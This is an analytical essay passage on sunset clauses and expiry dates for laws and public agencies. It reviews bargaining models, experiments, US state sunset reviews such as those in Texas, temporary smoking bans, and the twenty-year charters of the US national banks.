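*Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) uses a different model, whose results favour permanence. In it, two parties divide a fixed budget each period between a public good and private transfers. Discretionary spending on the public good falls to zero unless the parties agree on it again, much as if it had a sunset clause that took effect every year. Mandatory spending continues until they agree to change it.

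Bowen, Chen and Eraslan find that mandatory programmes lead to more spending on the public good. Both parties also expect to do better with them, before either knows who will hold power, when the parties are patient, power changes hands often and they are not very polarised. A party that expects to lose office has reason to value a programme that its successor can't end alone. However, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan assume a stable economic environment, so their model leaves out the changing needs that cause gridlock in Dziuda and Loeper's model.

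Bowen, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, combine the two problems. In their model, two parties with changing preferences bargain over spending on a public good. Each period, one party is chosen at random to make a proposal, and the other must agree to it. If spending always reverts to zero without a new agreement, the outcome varies with the proposer, which the researchers call political risk. If spending always continues at its previous level instead, the outcome either varies with the proposer or stays at that level when it should change.

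The regulator in the worked example shows why political risk is bad for both sides. If a coin toss decides who proposes the renewal, the outcome is 4 or almost 8. Suppose that each side's loss is the square of its distance from its ideal, so that loss grows faster than distance. Each side then has an even chance of losing nothing or about 16, for an average of about 8. If the outcome were certain to be 6, each would lose only 4. Both would prefer to settle on 6 in advance, but once the coin has landed, the side that gets to propose has no reason to offer it.

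Bowen and colleagues show that the parties can avoid both problems by combining lasting and temporary spending. When the public good will be worth less next year, the first proposer can set the lasting programme at next year's efficient level and add a temporary supplement for this year. Over longer periods this combination is not enough, but sunset provisions with well-chosen dates restore efficiency.

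The parties can choose the dates well only if they know in advance how their preferences will change. For when they don't, Bowen and colleagues consider rules tied to measurable conditions, such as US unemployment benefits that last longer in a recession. The founders of a new regulator seldom have an equally good indicator, and a regulator is harder to enlarge or shrink each year than a budget. The models therefore give reasons to mix permanent and temporary provisions, but they offer little guidance on how many years a particular body should last.

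The nearest legislative equivalent to such a rule is what Underhill and Ayres call a conditional sunset, under which a law expires unless an evaluation finds that it has worked. In one version, the legislature must still vote to renew the law after a favourable finding. In another, a favourable finding keeps the law in force automatically, so the evidence determines what happens if the legislature does not act. The second version protects a successful body from a hostile veto, but it gives the evaluator much of the legislature's power over renewal.

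### Whether end dates help laws pass

If an end date reduces what opponents stand to lose, it should make a bill easier to pass. Fagan and Bilgel tested this in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking* (2015), using bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). According to Underhill and Ayres, the random sample contained 1,025 bills, about 31 percent of which had a time limit. Of those with a time limit, 13 percent became law, compared with 5 percent of the others.

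This gap could understate the benefit of an end date, because sponsors may add one when a bill is in trouble. It could also overstate the benefit, because bills that fund a programme for a few years may be likely both to have a time limit and to pass. To isolate the effect, Fagan and Bilgel used the number of children a legislator had, which they assumed influenced the choice of an end date but was otherwise unrelated to the bill's prospects. They estimated the average effect of an end date on passage at 60 percent, and at about 20 percent for bills that already included one.

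An effect of 60 percentage points would be very hard to reconcile with a raw gap of eight points. A 60 percent proportional increase would raise a bill's chance of passing from 5 percent to 8 percent, which is plausible but modest. The method is also open to doubt, because legislators with large families may differ from others in age, religion or party, any of which could affect whether their bills pass. The study is better evidence that end dates and passage are correlated than it is of the size of the effect.

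To find out whose minds an end date changes, which passage rates cannot show, Underhill and Ayres ran an experiment in autumn 2019 with 1,639 US adults recruited online. Each participant read about one bill, intended either to reduce deaths from drug overdoses or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. The bill was liberal, neutral or conservative. For example, the liberal drug bill legalised supervised sites for drug use, and the conservative one increased the penalties for possession.

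The bill was also either permanent, set to expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, or set to expire after five years unless the health department certified that it had worked. Combined with the two topics and three political leanings, this made 18 versions. Underhill and Ayres included a study of the law's effects in every version, so the experiment comes close to comparing a sunset clause with an evaluation alone.

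Across all participants, the end dates had no detectable effect on support. On a seven-point scale the estimates were -0.003 points for the ordinary sunset and 0.056 for the conditional one. The averages for liberals and conservatives suggest a more complicated pattern:

| Participants and bill | Permanent | Ordinary sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, conservative bill | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
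| Conservatives, liberal bill | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals, liberal bill | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives, conservative bill | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Liberals' willingness to accept conservative bills rose by a little over half a point, but conservatives became no more willing to accept liberal ones. Underhill and Ayres call this one-sided compromise a "sucker" effect. They suggest that frequent use of sunset clauses could gradually make the law more conservative if legislators behaved the same way.

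That conclusion needs much stronger evidence. Only about 60 conservatives read each version of the liberal bills, and the standard errors are too large to rule out a rise in support as big as the liberals'. Underhill and Ayres acknowledge that the subgroups were underpowered, that they did not correct for multiple tests, and that both policy goals were fairly liberal. Even with an end date, liberals' average support for the conservative bills remained below the midpoint of the scale. An end date might persuade a few people who are close to indifferent, but in this experiment it did not turn opponents into supporters.

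Participants thought that an end date made Congress less likely to keep a law that proved ineffective. Sponsors hope to offer this reassurance, but people's expectations are weak evidence of what Congress does.

Sponsors can also use an end date to make a bill look cheaper. Underhill and Ayres give the example of the 2017 US tax law, which was projected to cost $1.5 trillion over ten years with its end dates and $2.2 trillion without them. An end date used this way may help a law pass even if nobody intends to reconsider it.

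### Lobbying at each renewal

According to Underhill and Ayres, the legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argues that sunset provisions let legislators extract concessions from interest groups that fear losing a favoured policy. The beneficiaries of a permanent law have less to fear, because repealing it would take a new statute. When a law is about to expire, a legislator can threaten its beneficiaries just by delaying renewal. On this view, some politicians may prefer a series of short renewals to a lasting decision, because each renewal brings the lobbyists back.

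Gersen replies that groups will not pay as much for a law that may soon end. Suppose a rule is worth 1 a year to an industry, and the industry values each year's benefit at nine tenths of the previous year's. If the rule lasts forever, it is worth 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10 today. Five years of it are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1. If the industry pays 4.1 now and again at every renewal, its payments are also worth 10 today, so the end date changes the timing of the payments but not their total value today.

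This answers the claim that temporary laws must cost interest groups more. But Gersen accepts that legislators may get more in total from a series of short deals than from one long one, and he lists the extraction of payments from interest groups as one of the questions that temporary laws raise.

His reply also works best for groups that could take the end date into account when the law passed. A firm that later builds its business around the rule has more to lose at renewal than it did when the law passed, so legislators can ask more of it. Pierson counts this kind of adaptation among the sources of lock-in.

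Gersen acknowledges that organising also has a fixed cost. A trade association with a permanent office can return for every renewal at little extra expense, which adds to the risk that few outsiders will take part in a quiet year. Frequent expiry could therefore give the regulated industry more influence over the body at each renewal, even if its total spending on lobbying stayed the same.

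## Effects that last after a law expires

When a law lapses, officials can no longer enforce it, but people may go on behaving as it required. If they do, this helps legislators who wanted to end a bad habit, but it also means that those who set an end date so that they could undo a mistake will only partly undo it.

### How a temporary ban could have lasting effects

In *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law*, Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2014) argue that a temporary law can move people from one stable pattern of behaviour to another, which then holds without the law. They call such a pattern an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change. Their main example is smoking in bars, where they argue that the same customers, with the same tastes, could support two very different outcomes. This is their reply to a libertarian who might argue that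 if nearly every bar allows smoking, customers must want it, because otherwise some owner would earn more by banning it.

Suppose that 19 of a town's 20 bars allow smoking. Young people visit four or five bars in an evening, and the nonsmokers most dislike going home in clothes that smell of smoke. Half an hour in a smoky bar is enough to cause nearly all of the smell. If a second bar bans smoking, the nonsmokers will still spend part of the evening in smoky ones, so the bar loses its smokers and gains nobody. But if ten bars were smoke-free, nonsmokers could spend the whole evening in them. An owner who went back to allowing smoking would lose all the nonsmokers and gain only a few of the smokers, who already have ten other bars to choose from.

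A ban could move the town from the first outcome to the second. In another illustration, 95 percent of a city's restaurants allow smoking until a two-year ban reduces the share to zero. When the ban ends, some owners allow smoking again, but the share rises only to 10 percent because no other owner would gain by following them. If the city had only one equilibrium, the share would return to 95 percent.

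A temporary smoking ban is useful when the council doesn't know how many restaurants should allow smoking, or whether a second equilibrium exists at all, because it can find out by watching what owners do after the ban ends. The ban has to lapse for this to work, since nobody would learn whether the new behaviour could survive without it if the council kept renewing it. If the council already knew that 10 percent of restaurants should allow smoking, it could license that many instead.

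Ginsburg and colleagues express the conditions as an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that a better equilibrium exists and *B* the gain from reaching it. People pay a switching cost *SC1* to comply with the ban. Afterwards they pay *SC2* to move to the new equilibrium if there is one, or *SC0* to return to the old one if there isn't. The ban is worthwhile if

*pB* > *SC1* + *p* × *SC2* + (1 − *p*) × *SC0*

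Suppose *B* is 10, *SC1* and *SC0* are 2 each, and *SC2* is 1. If *p* is 50 percent, the expected gain of 5 exceeds the expected cost of 3.5. If *p* is 30 percent, the gain is 3 and the cost is 3.7, so the council should leave things as they are. The formula has no separate term for the burden of a complete ban while it lasts, which the paper acknowledges elsewhere. The paper also concedes that a council unsure whether a better equilibrium exists can't know *B* with any certainty.

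The ban also has to change what people do. Owners who expect it to end soon may put off buying smoke-free furniture, and inspectors may not bother to enforce it. People can take about two years to adapt, so a short ban may end before their habits and expectations change. For rules where compliance is easy to measure, Ginsburg and colleagues suggest replacing the fixed expiry date with a condition, such as eighteen months of high compliance.

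### Champaign and Stockholm

The three law professors knew of no smoking ban designed to be temporary, so they studied one that was soon repealed. Champaign, Illinois, banned smoking in bars from 31 January 2007 and repealed the ban on 15 May, after its opponents had won seats on the city council. Every bar had allowed smoking before the ban, and compliance was almost complete while it lasted. After the repeal, 20 of the 50 bars they observed stayed smoke-free. The owner of one of them had opposed the ban on libertarian grounds but found that he preferred the cleaner air.

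However, two weeks before the repeal, the Illinois House had passed a statewide ban, which took effect in January 2008. Some owners said they saw no point in switching back for a few months, although others said the state ban had not influenced them. Champaign's own ban lasted only three and a half months, much less than the two years people may need to adapt. It also had no end date, so owners had less reason to hedge than under a sunset clause. The study shows a repeal doesn't always restore the old behaviour at once, but it can't show how many bars would have stayed smoke-free in the long run.

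Stockholm charged drivers to enter the city at busy times in a trial set to run from January to July 2006. Traffic fell by 22 percent during the trial but then rose almost to its old level, so the trial had little lasting effect on driving. Public opinion did change, however. Opposition to the charge ran as high as 75 percent when the trial began, whereas in May only 41 percent of residents thought the trial a bad idea, though these polls may not have asked the same question. In September, 52 percent of voters approved a permanent charge, which began in August 2007. The trial seems to have helped make that law possible.

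### Residual effects

In *After the sunset*, Frank Fagan (2013) argues that an expired law can go on influencing how organisations behave, and whether people comply, where compliance never depended on enforcement. Earlier work on temporary laws had assumed that their effects stopped on the expiry date. Fagan's book *Law and the limits of government* traces the long-term effects through social norms, including how people stop enforcing a norm on one another and on themselves, so an effect that outlasts a law may still fade.

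Legislators may misjudge a law's value if they count only the years it is in force. If a five-year rule shapes behaviour for ten years, they should weigh the costs and benefits of all ten when deciding whether to pass it. Kysar (2011) objects to the lobbying around renewals and doubts that sunset provisions usually give lawmakers more information or flexibility. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find her case for permanent laws compelling for tax but think she applies it too broadly. Residual effects support her doubt about flexibility, because letting a law lapse may not restore the earlier situation.

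The smoking model leads to the same warning. If a city's bars can settle into several patterns, a failed experiment may leave them in a worse one than before. Ginsburg and colleagues note that the city might then need another temporary law to restore the earlier pattern.

### Which sources of lock-in an end date can reach

An end date cannot undo spending that people have already made. Some Champaign owners stayed smoke-free partly because they would have had to reinstall air-purification equipment. Fagan and Levmore (2017) similarly argue that when a law imposes burdens at once and brings benefits later, the sunk costs influence what later generations do. An end date can reduce sunk investment only in advance, by discouraging people from buying things that would pay off after the law expires.

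Habits formed under a law can also survive its expiry, especially if they are easy to keep up. Seat belts feel uncomfortable at first, but most drivers soon put them on out of habit. Ginsburg and colleagues therefore suggest that states could phase out long-standing seat-belt laws, perhaps with an exception for new drivers. They do not test this, and people would die if they were wrong. Stockholm's drivers had seven months to form new habits, but leaving the car at home may have remained inconvenient.

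When people follow a pattern because others do, it matters whether a law interrupts the pattern or merely stops requiring it. During the Great Depression, depositors rushed to withdraw their money because others were doing so. President Franklin Roosevelt's bank holidays interrupted this pattern by closing the banks for a few days, which generally stopped the runs, according to Ginsburg and colleagues. A law that requires everyone to use one technical standard does not interrupt the pattern when it lapses. Each firm may then leave the standard, but none will want to be the only one to do so. As with Britain's metric system, a known date could help firms move together, but only if they agree on a replacement.

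An end date can strengthen organised beneficiaries by giving them a reason to stay organised. Malaysia's experience suggests that removing a benefit on schedule can be hard. The commission that drafted its constitution in 1957 recommended reserving some public-service posts, business licences and university scholarships for Malays, and suggested that these provisions expire fifteen years after independence. The preferences were still largely intact in 2014. Lobbying was one reason, but the government also expanded its policy in response to ethnic violence.

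Of the sources of lock-in, an end date can affect expectations most. If people believe that a law will end, they have less reason to invest in it, train for it or build other rules around it. That belief is hard to sustain if legislatures usually renew such laws. According to WFD (2022), a British public body that supports democracy abroad, sunset clauses often fail to limit how long emergency legislation lasts.

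### A licensing body that closes after five years

Suppose a legislature sets up a body to license firms in a risky trade and abolishes it after five years. By then the firms have built compliance departments, insurers use the body's risk categories to set premiums, and its former inspectors run private auditing companies.

When a licensing law ends, firms no longer pay for a licence or face fines for lacking one, and newcomers can open without permission. But insurers still need to price risk, so they may keep the law's categories and ask for an audit. If firms can't trade without insurance, the audit becomes a private licence. Firms can look for an insurer with different requirements, but a rejected applicant may have lost a right of appeal, and the legislature no longer sets the standard.

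How much of a law's effect remains after it expires depends partly on what firms expected at the start. Suppose a compliance department costs 30 to build and 3 a year to run, while outside consultants cost 8 a year. Over five years, the department costs 45 and consultants cost 40, so a firm that is sure the regulatory body will close after five years hires consultants. Over ten years, the department costs 60 and consultants cost 80. Building the department is cheaper on average if the firm thinks the legislature is more than 20% likely to renew the body for another five years. The end date therefore has to be highly credible to keep this firm from building one.

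Now suppose the body does close, and insurers offer a discount worth 5 a year to firms that still meet its standards. A firm with a department spends 3 to save 5, so it keeps meeting them. A firm that relied on consultants would have to spend 8, so it stops. A newcomer would have to spend 30 on a department to gain 2 a year, which would take fifteen years to pay off, so it goes without the discount. Established firms with departments then pay 2 a year less than newcomers, even though anyone may legally enter the trade.

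A practice that outlasts the law isn't necessarily bad. The discount may exist because audited firms have fewer accidents. If so, the temporary law got firms to adopt a useful practice that none would have paid to start alone. The practice counts as lock-in only if firms are passing up a better way to control the risk.

### When an end date restores choice

An end date is most likely to restore choice if it comes before these commitments accumulate. In the example, that means before firms build departments and insurers rewrite their policies, but legislators would then have little evidence about the body's work. A later date can also preserve choice if people believe from the start that the law will expire on that date and so commit less, as the firm that hired consultants did.

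A law meant to break an old pattern works only if people commit to a new one. A bar owner who keeps the ashtrays in a cupboard and waits for a smoking ban to end makes the ban easier to reverse but less likely to change anything. Legislators can't fully have both easy reversal and lasting change, so they need to decide whether the end date is meant to let people keep a new habit or return to the old one.

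Lawmakers can also choose what rule will apply after a law expires. Ayres (2014), in *Extempore*, replies to the smoking article that a ban need not be followed by complete freedom. Bars might, for example, return to smoking only if a majority or supermajority of owners voted for it. He also describes a trial at Yale Law School, which had held its autumn exams in January for about a century and moved them to December for a few years. Ayres proposed that December exams should continue only if two-thirds of the faculty voted for them, to overcome the bias towards whatever arrangement was in place. But under that rule, just over a third of the faculty could end a change that most of their colleagues had come to prefer.

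## Sunset laws for state agencies in the United States

Much of the evidence about expiry dates for public bodies comes from the American states. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (1994), counts four states that passed a sunset law in 1976, nineteen in 1977 and thirteen over the next four years. States that were usually slow to adopt new policies were among the quickest to pass one. Earlier work by Keith Hamm and Roby Robertson, which Daniels cites, may explain why. They found that sunset laws appealed most to states with large bureaucracies and less professional legislatures, which usually have part-time members and few staff. Such a legislature has trouble tracking its agencies, and a sunset law requires the agencies to explain themselves to it.

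### Why a third of the states gave up

Sunset laws ended many agencies at first. Common Cause counted 271 terminations by 1982. In a survey of the states published in 1990, Richard Kearney counted 325 by January 1989. If they counted in the same way, five out of six of the terminations up to 1989 came in the first six years. Some states created agencies faster than they ended them. Florida terminated 90 after 1978 and set up 104.

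By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with sunset laws had stopped using them. Kearney, quoted by McMurtry, said this was because reviews were expensive and time-consuming, interest groups lobbied hard, few citizens took part, and fewer agencies were abolished than people had hoped. He also found that all of these states except Illinois had legislatures with little capacity for detailed evaluation. This lack of capacity had made sunset laws attractive, but it also made them hard to use. Alabama's legislature, for example, took on more reviews than it could seriously carry out.

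Illinois had ended 50 agencies and Arkansas 28 before they gave up sunset reviews, so a lack of terminations can't fully explain why states stopped. Some may have run out of easy targets. South Carolina stopped in 1998 after its legislature found that the reviews cost far more than the state gained by eliminating programmes, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). Georgia's agencies used to expire every six years unless the legislature renewed them, but since 1992 they have continued unless the legislature passes a bill to end them, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*.

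How many states still have sunset laws depends on the definition. In a 2001 survey that drew replies from 45 states, 16 reported a working sunset process and 16 reported that they had abandoned one, though half of the latter had replaced it with another kind of review. McMurtry put the number of active laws in 2002 at 18 or more. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, use a looser definition, under which only three states had never had a sunset law. Their figures for 2010 place some states in more than one group:

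| Type of law | What comes up for review | States | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Every agency created by statute, on a fixed schedule | 10 | Alabama, Ohio |
| Regulatory | Licensing and regulatory boards only | 8 | Colorado, Maryland |
| Selective | Certain agencies and regulatory boards | 12 | California, Texas |
| Discretionary | Whatever the legislature chooses | 6 | Oregon, Washington |
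| Individual clauses | Particular laws that contain an end date | 10 | New York, Wisconsin |

Baugus and Bose also collected the results of 505 reviews in eleven states, most of them from the decade before 2015. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards or laws under review, or 21 percent. But 79 of those were in Ohio, which reviews many minor boards and temporary committees. In the other ten states the share was 11 percent, and four of those states ended nothing at all. (At the average risk that Lewis found for federal agencies, more than a third would close within twelve years.)

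Many of the boards that survived were changed, and other bodies took over the work of some that were abolished. After a review in 2002, Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, because it had too few licensees to cover its costs. A committee under the state's nursing board took over its work.

### How Texas reviews an agency

Texas passed its sunset law in 1977, and several federal bills have copied it. The Texas law now covers 134 bodies, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025). Each body has an expiry date in its own statute, typically twelve years after its last renewal. Legislators can move the date, as when they postponed the expiry of the board that licenses veterinarians from 2027 to 2033.

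An agency that expires in 2027 had to submit a self-evaluation by September 2025. In it, the agency describes its work and performance and lists problems it thinks the reviewers should consider. The Sunset Advisory Commission, which consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, then reviews the agency. The lieutenant governor, who presides over the state Senate, appoints half of the commission's members, and the speaker of the House appoints the other half.

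The commission's staff spend three to eight months on each agency. They interview officials, compare other states and take confidential comments from the public. The law requires them to consider, among other things, whether the agency duplicates another agency's work and whether it could protect the public with less burdensome rules. For a body that licenses an occupation, they must also consider whether market forces or private certification could serve the same purpose. They publish a report with their findings and recommendations.

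The commission then holds a public hearing, where the agency responds to the report and anyone may testify. About a month later, the commission meets again and votes on each recommendation, including whether the agency should continue. It can order management changes on its own, but changes in the law have to go into a sunset bill, which legislators on the commission traditionally sponsor. The bill goes through the Legislature like any other, and the governor can veto it.

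If no bill passes, the agency expires on its sunset date but keeps its full powers for one more year while it winds up its affairs. Its property and records then go to another state agency. The Legislature holds a regular session only every second year, from January to about the end of May, so it may have no other chance to renew the agency in time unless the governor calls a special session.

Some bodies, such as river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, are reviewed with no risk of abolition. The commission itself continues unless the Legislature passes a bill to end it, which it nearly did in 1993.

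### What Texas has to show for it

The Sunset Advisory Commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. As a result, 42 agencies and programmes ended outright, and another 54 merged with others or handed over their work. These outcomes account for about 16 percent of reviews. The share of agencies that ended is probably higher, since the same agency can be reviewed several times. The commission must have changed how it classifies outcomes, because in 2001 it counted 44 abolitions, two more than it does now, and 11 mergers.

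Even when an agency lapses, its work may continue. In 2025 the reviewers reported that the Texas Lottery Commission often played a passive role in critical functions and had no clear vision for its future. The Legislature passed neither of the two bills that would have continued the agency, so it ceased to exist on 1 September. The lottery continued under a separate law, which moved it to the state's general licensing department, adopted many of the reviewers' recommendations and set a new expiry date in 2029.

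The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission claims $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar the state has spent on it. Such figures rest on fiscal notes, which forecast how a bill will affect the budget. The Legislative Budget Board prepares these notes, but the commission's staff help to calculate them, according to the commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2012). The total is therefore a sum of expected gains, estimated partly by the commission that claims credit for them.

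The Sunset Advisory Commission expects its recommendations from the 2025 session to save $135 million over five years, after costs. Its staff attribute more than $147 million to a plan for placing prisoners in rehabilitation programmes sooner, so without that plan the package would cost money. The commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025) puts the saving from the prisons bill at $1.5 million over the first two years and $151 million over five, so most of it is expected after the first two years and cannot yet be checked.

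Judging from earlier totals, the first reviews appear to have saved the most. The commission estimated savings of $720 million for 1982 to 2001, or $38 million a year. A Nevada study cited by Baugus and Bose gives $784 million for 1982 to 2009, which leaves about $8 million a year for the later period if the two totals are comparable. The decline was not steady, however, since *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill 2017) reports a total of $980 million.

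How often legislators follow the commission's advice may be a better measure of its influence. Since 2001 they have enacted 80 percent of the changes in law it recommended. The commission also orders some management changes directly. Agencies report their own progress on these, and the state auditor checks some of the changes they report as complete.

### Did sunset laws make states richer?

In *An Iridescent Sunset*, Quandt and Jones (2026) look for a much larger benefit, an increase in a state's total economic output. Their study first appeared in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025, and the 2026 publication contains the data and code. They followed the states from 1963 to 2022 and distinguished three types of sunset law. Agencies expire under agency-based laws, individual regulations expire under rule-based laws, and the executive branch starts the process under executive-led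 laws, as in Idaho.

Quandt and Jones used two methods. The first is difference-in-differences. If output per person rises by $6,000 in a state that adopts a sunset law and by $4,000 in similar states without one, this method attributes the $2,000 difference to the law. Because states adopted their laws in different years, Quandt and Jones used a staggered version that measures each group of adopters from its own adoption date. The calculation is valid only if the adopters would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the comparison states. Quandt and Jones assume this is true after adjusting for measured differences between the two groups.

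In their second method, synthetic control, the researchers study one state at a time. They compare its economy with a weighted average of other states that closely tracked it before the law, and treat any later gap as the law's effect.

The estimated gains from agency-based laws are very large. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute gives a rise of about 27 percent in output per person, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption. The summary published with the data gives 59.8 percent, or $14,000. The estimated gains tapered off about five years after adoption. Some early adopters did very well, but the estimates for other groups were small or even negative. The average also fell meaningfully when the researchers excluded states that had no good match.

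Only Tennessee produced a robust result with synthetic controls. Since 1991 its new regulations have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them, and output per person rose by about $3,000 more than in the synthetic Tennessee. The estimates for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive, and Idaho's change was too recent to judge, according to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*. Quandt and Jones think that sunset laws work by "cleaning house", with the first reviews removing a backlog of low-value agencies and rules. This would lift the economy once without permanently raising its growth rate. The early peak in terminations and in Texas's savings fits this account.

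The effect seems implausibly large. A gain of 27 percent in ten years requires about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, which is more than output per person in the United States normally grows in a year. On Kearney's figures, the states had ended an average of nine agencies each by 1989, and it is hard to see how that could have made their residents a quarter richer.

Oil is a more plausible cause of at least part of the gain. Daniels's list of adopters includes Alaska, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming, which all produced oil or gas, while Michigan, New York and Ohio were among the 14 states that had not adopted a law by 1982. Energy prices soared in the late 1970s and fell in the 1980s, and the older industrial states went through a severe recession in between. Alaska passed its sunset law in 1977, the year oil began to flow through the trans-Alaska pipeline. An oil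 boom would also have produced gains that began in the late 1970s and faded after about five years. Comparing states with similar measured characteristics may remove some of this influence, but the estimate drops under stricter matching, which suggests that it depends heavily on the choice of comparison states.

The design also cannot separate the effect of a sunset law from that of other reforms the same legislators passed at about the same time. For Tennessee, anything else that helped the state after 1991, such as the growth of its car industry, would count as an effect of the law.

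Quandt is also chief economist and research director at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for policies of this kind in state legislatures. That doesn't make his results wrong, but others need to check them against the public data before anyone relies on them. An earlier comparison by Jonathan Waller, which Baugus and Bose cite, found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than other states, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

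### A tool for controlling the governor's agencies

Baugus and Bose doubt that legislatures keep sunset laws mainly for efficiency. Once a legislature has created an agency, the governor runs it, and it tends to drift towards the governor's preferences. The legislature can threaten to cut an agency's budget, but the agency often sits inside a large department, and few people will believe that legislators would cripple the department to discipline one agency. Most state legislatures also work part-time, so they know much less than the officials they oversee.

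An expiry date gives legislators a more precise threat, because they can end a single agency by doing nothing. On this theory, a sunset law can work well even if almost every agency survives, because the survivors have moved closer to what legislators want.

Baugus and Bose initially expected to find that legislators used the reviews to extract donations and favours, the motive Kysar describes. They reasoned that party leaders would then want control of the committees involved. Of the 25 states with usable information, only five had committees more partisan than the legislature as a whole, and leaders took part in only four. This evidence against the motive is indirect, and they don't rule it out.

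Baugus and Bose's direct evidence for their own theory is also thin, and much of it consists of statements by legislators. Carl Parker, a Texas state senator, thought that a legislator had little chance of getting answers from an agency "unless your vote is essential to their continued operation". Baugus and Bose also cite the Texas dental board, which the Legislature allowed to expire after it failed to reach a compromise with another board, though Texas has a dental board again today. They do not measure whether agencies change their policies to suit the legislature as a review approaches.

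### The medical board and the plumbing board

Two later disputes in Texas support the claim that an expiry date creates leverage, but that leverage did not benefit the legislature as a whole.

The Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, was due to expire in 2017, along with four boards for psychologists, counsellors, family therapists and social workers. Hardly anyone wanted to stop licensing doctors, but Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor, used the boards' renewal as leverage to press the House to accept limits on property taxes and a bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use. The regular session ended without a renewal, and Governor Greg Abbott called a special session. *The Texas Sunset Review Process*, from the Texas Comptroller, describes the sunset legislation as the key reason for calling it. The Legislature renewed the boards for two years, but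 the bathroom bill failed.

Here one chamber's leader used the expiry date against the other chamber, over matters unrelated to medicine. The governor also gained power, since only he can call a special session in Texas and set its agenda. Patrick's threat was weak because his own side needed doctors as much as the House did.

In 2019, a sunset bill would have abolished the Texas State Board of Plumbing Examiners and moved the licensing of plumbers to the state's general licensing department. Many plumbers objected, and the House rejected the final version. But the same bill was needed to keep the regulation of plumbers in force, so rejecting it also meant letting the board expire. Governor Greg Abbott extended the board until 2021 by executive order, using emergency powers that dated from Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

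The Legislature failed to agree and the governor decided what happened to the board, which is nearly the reverse of what Baugus and Bose would predict. If a governor can cancel a lapse, agencies have less reason to fear one. Both boards still exist and are next due for review in 2033.

### The threat or the review?

The sunset review had already identified a problem and proposed a remedy before the trouble in 2017. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset Report to the 85th Legislature* (2017) recommended abolishing or merging five boards or agencies and strengthening the oversight of health professions. Reviewers had found serious backlogs in licensing and complaints at the four mental-health boards. Because the boards faced abolition, the Legislature needed a special session to keep them open, and it did not merge them until 2019.

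Texas also reviews bodies that can't expire. They made up nine of the 12 that the Sunset Advisory Commission examined before the 2025 session. Four were river authorities, which the commission ordered on its own authority to improve their planning and the way they award contracts. Changing the law takes time from a legislature that meets for about five months every two years, and legislators can leave a critical report off the agenda much more easily than an expiring agency. It would be useful to know how often they adopt recommendations for bodies that can expire and for those that can't.

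Without that comparison, the most reasonable judgement is that most of the benefit comes from the review, and that the expiry date matters mainly because it forces a vote. The threat of abolition probably makes agencies more cooperative, as Parker said, but it also lets anyone who can block a bill make demands. If expiry had a milder consequence than abolition, legislators would still be forced to vote, but the threat would be weaker. If the plumbing board's statute had transferred its work to another department on expiry, plumbers would have kept their licensing system whatever the House did, but opponents of the merger would have had to win a vote to prevent it.

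## Single mandates with an end date

The US Congress has written end dates into the laws that created particular bodies and powers, so supporters and opponents knew when they would debate them again. The Federal Reserve began with an end date and later became permanent, while other mandates continue through repeated renewals. One mandate ended because hardly anyone still defended it, and several lapsed even though most legislators wanted to keep them.

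### Three banks with twenty-year charters

Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States in 1791 for twenty years. The bank held the government's deposits, lent to the Treasury and issued notes that circulated across state lines. Albert Gallatin, the Treasury secretary, recommended renewing the charter because the bank had served the Treasury well. His opponents argued mostly from principle. They thought Congress had no constitutional power to charter a bank, and they disliked that foreigners owned most of its shares. Competing state banks also hoped to receive the government's deposits. In 1811 the House shelved the renewal by 65 votes to 64. The Senate split 17 to 17, and Vice President George Clinton cast the deciding vote against the bank.

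The United States went to war with Britain the next year. The Treasury struggled to borrow, and in 1814 most banks outside New England stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver. The war would have strained the old bank too, so it is hard to say how much of this the lapse caused. But these troubles changed minds, and in 1816 President James Madison, who had opposed the first bank as a congressman, signed a twenty-year charter for a second one.

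A House committee reported favourably on the second bank in 1830. Nicholas Biddle, the bank's president, applied for renewal in 1832, four years early, hoping that Andrew Jackson would not risk a veto just before an election. Congress passed the renewal, but Jackson vetoed it and won a second term. In his veto message, he relied mainly on constitutional arguments and on his objection to special privileges for rich and foreign shareholders. He began moving the government's deposits to state banks in 1833, so the bank had lost much of its importance by the time its federal charter ran out in 1836.

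The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 also gave the twelve regional Reserve Banks twenty-year charters, which would have expired in 1934. Congress removed the limit in February 1927 through the McFadden Act, which mainly concerned the branches national banks could open. The Reserve Banks now continue until Congress dissolves them.

If Congress had waited until 1934 to decide whether to renew the Federal Reserve, the vote would have come just after some 9,000 banks had failed. Many economists later held the system partly responsible for those failures. Congress might have replaced it with a better one, or deadlocked and let it lapse in the middle of a depression. Congress rebuilt the system anyway, without a deadline, when the Banking Act of 1935 moved control over monetary policy from the regional banks to Washington.

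All three institutions began with twenty-year terms, so the length of the term can't explain why only one survived. How their supporters handled the end date explains more. An early renewal failed in 1832 when it became an election issue, while another succeeded in 1927 as part of a bill on a different subject.

### Drug-review fees

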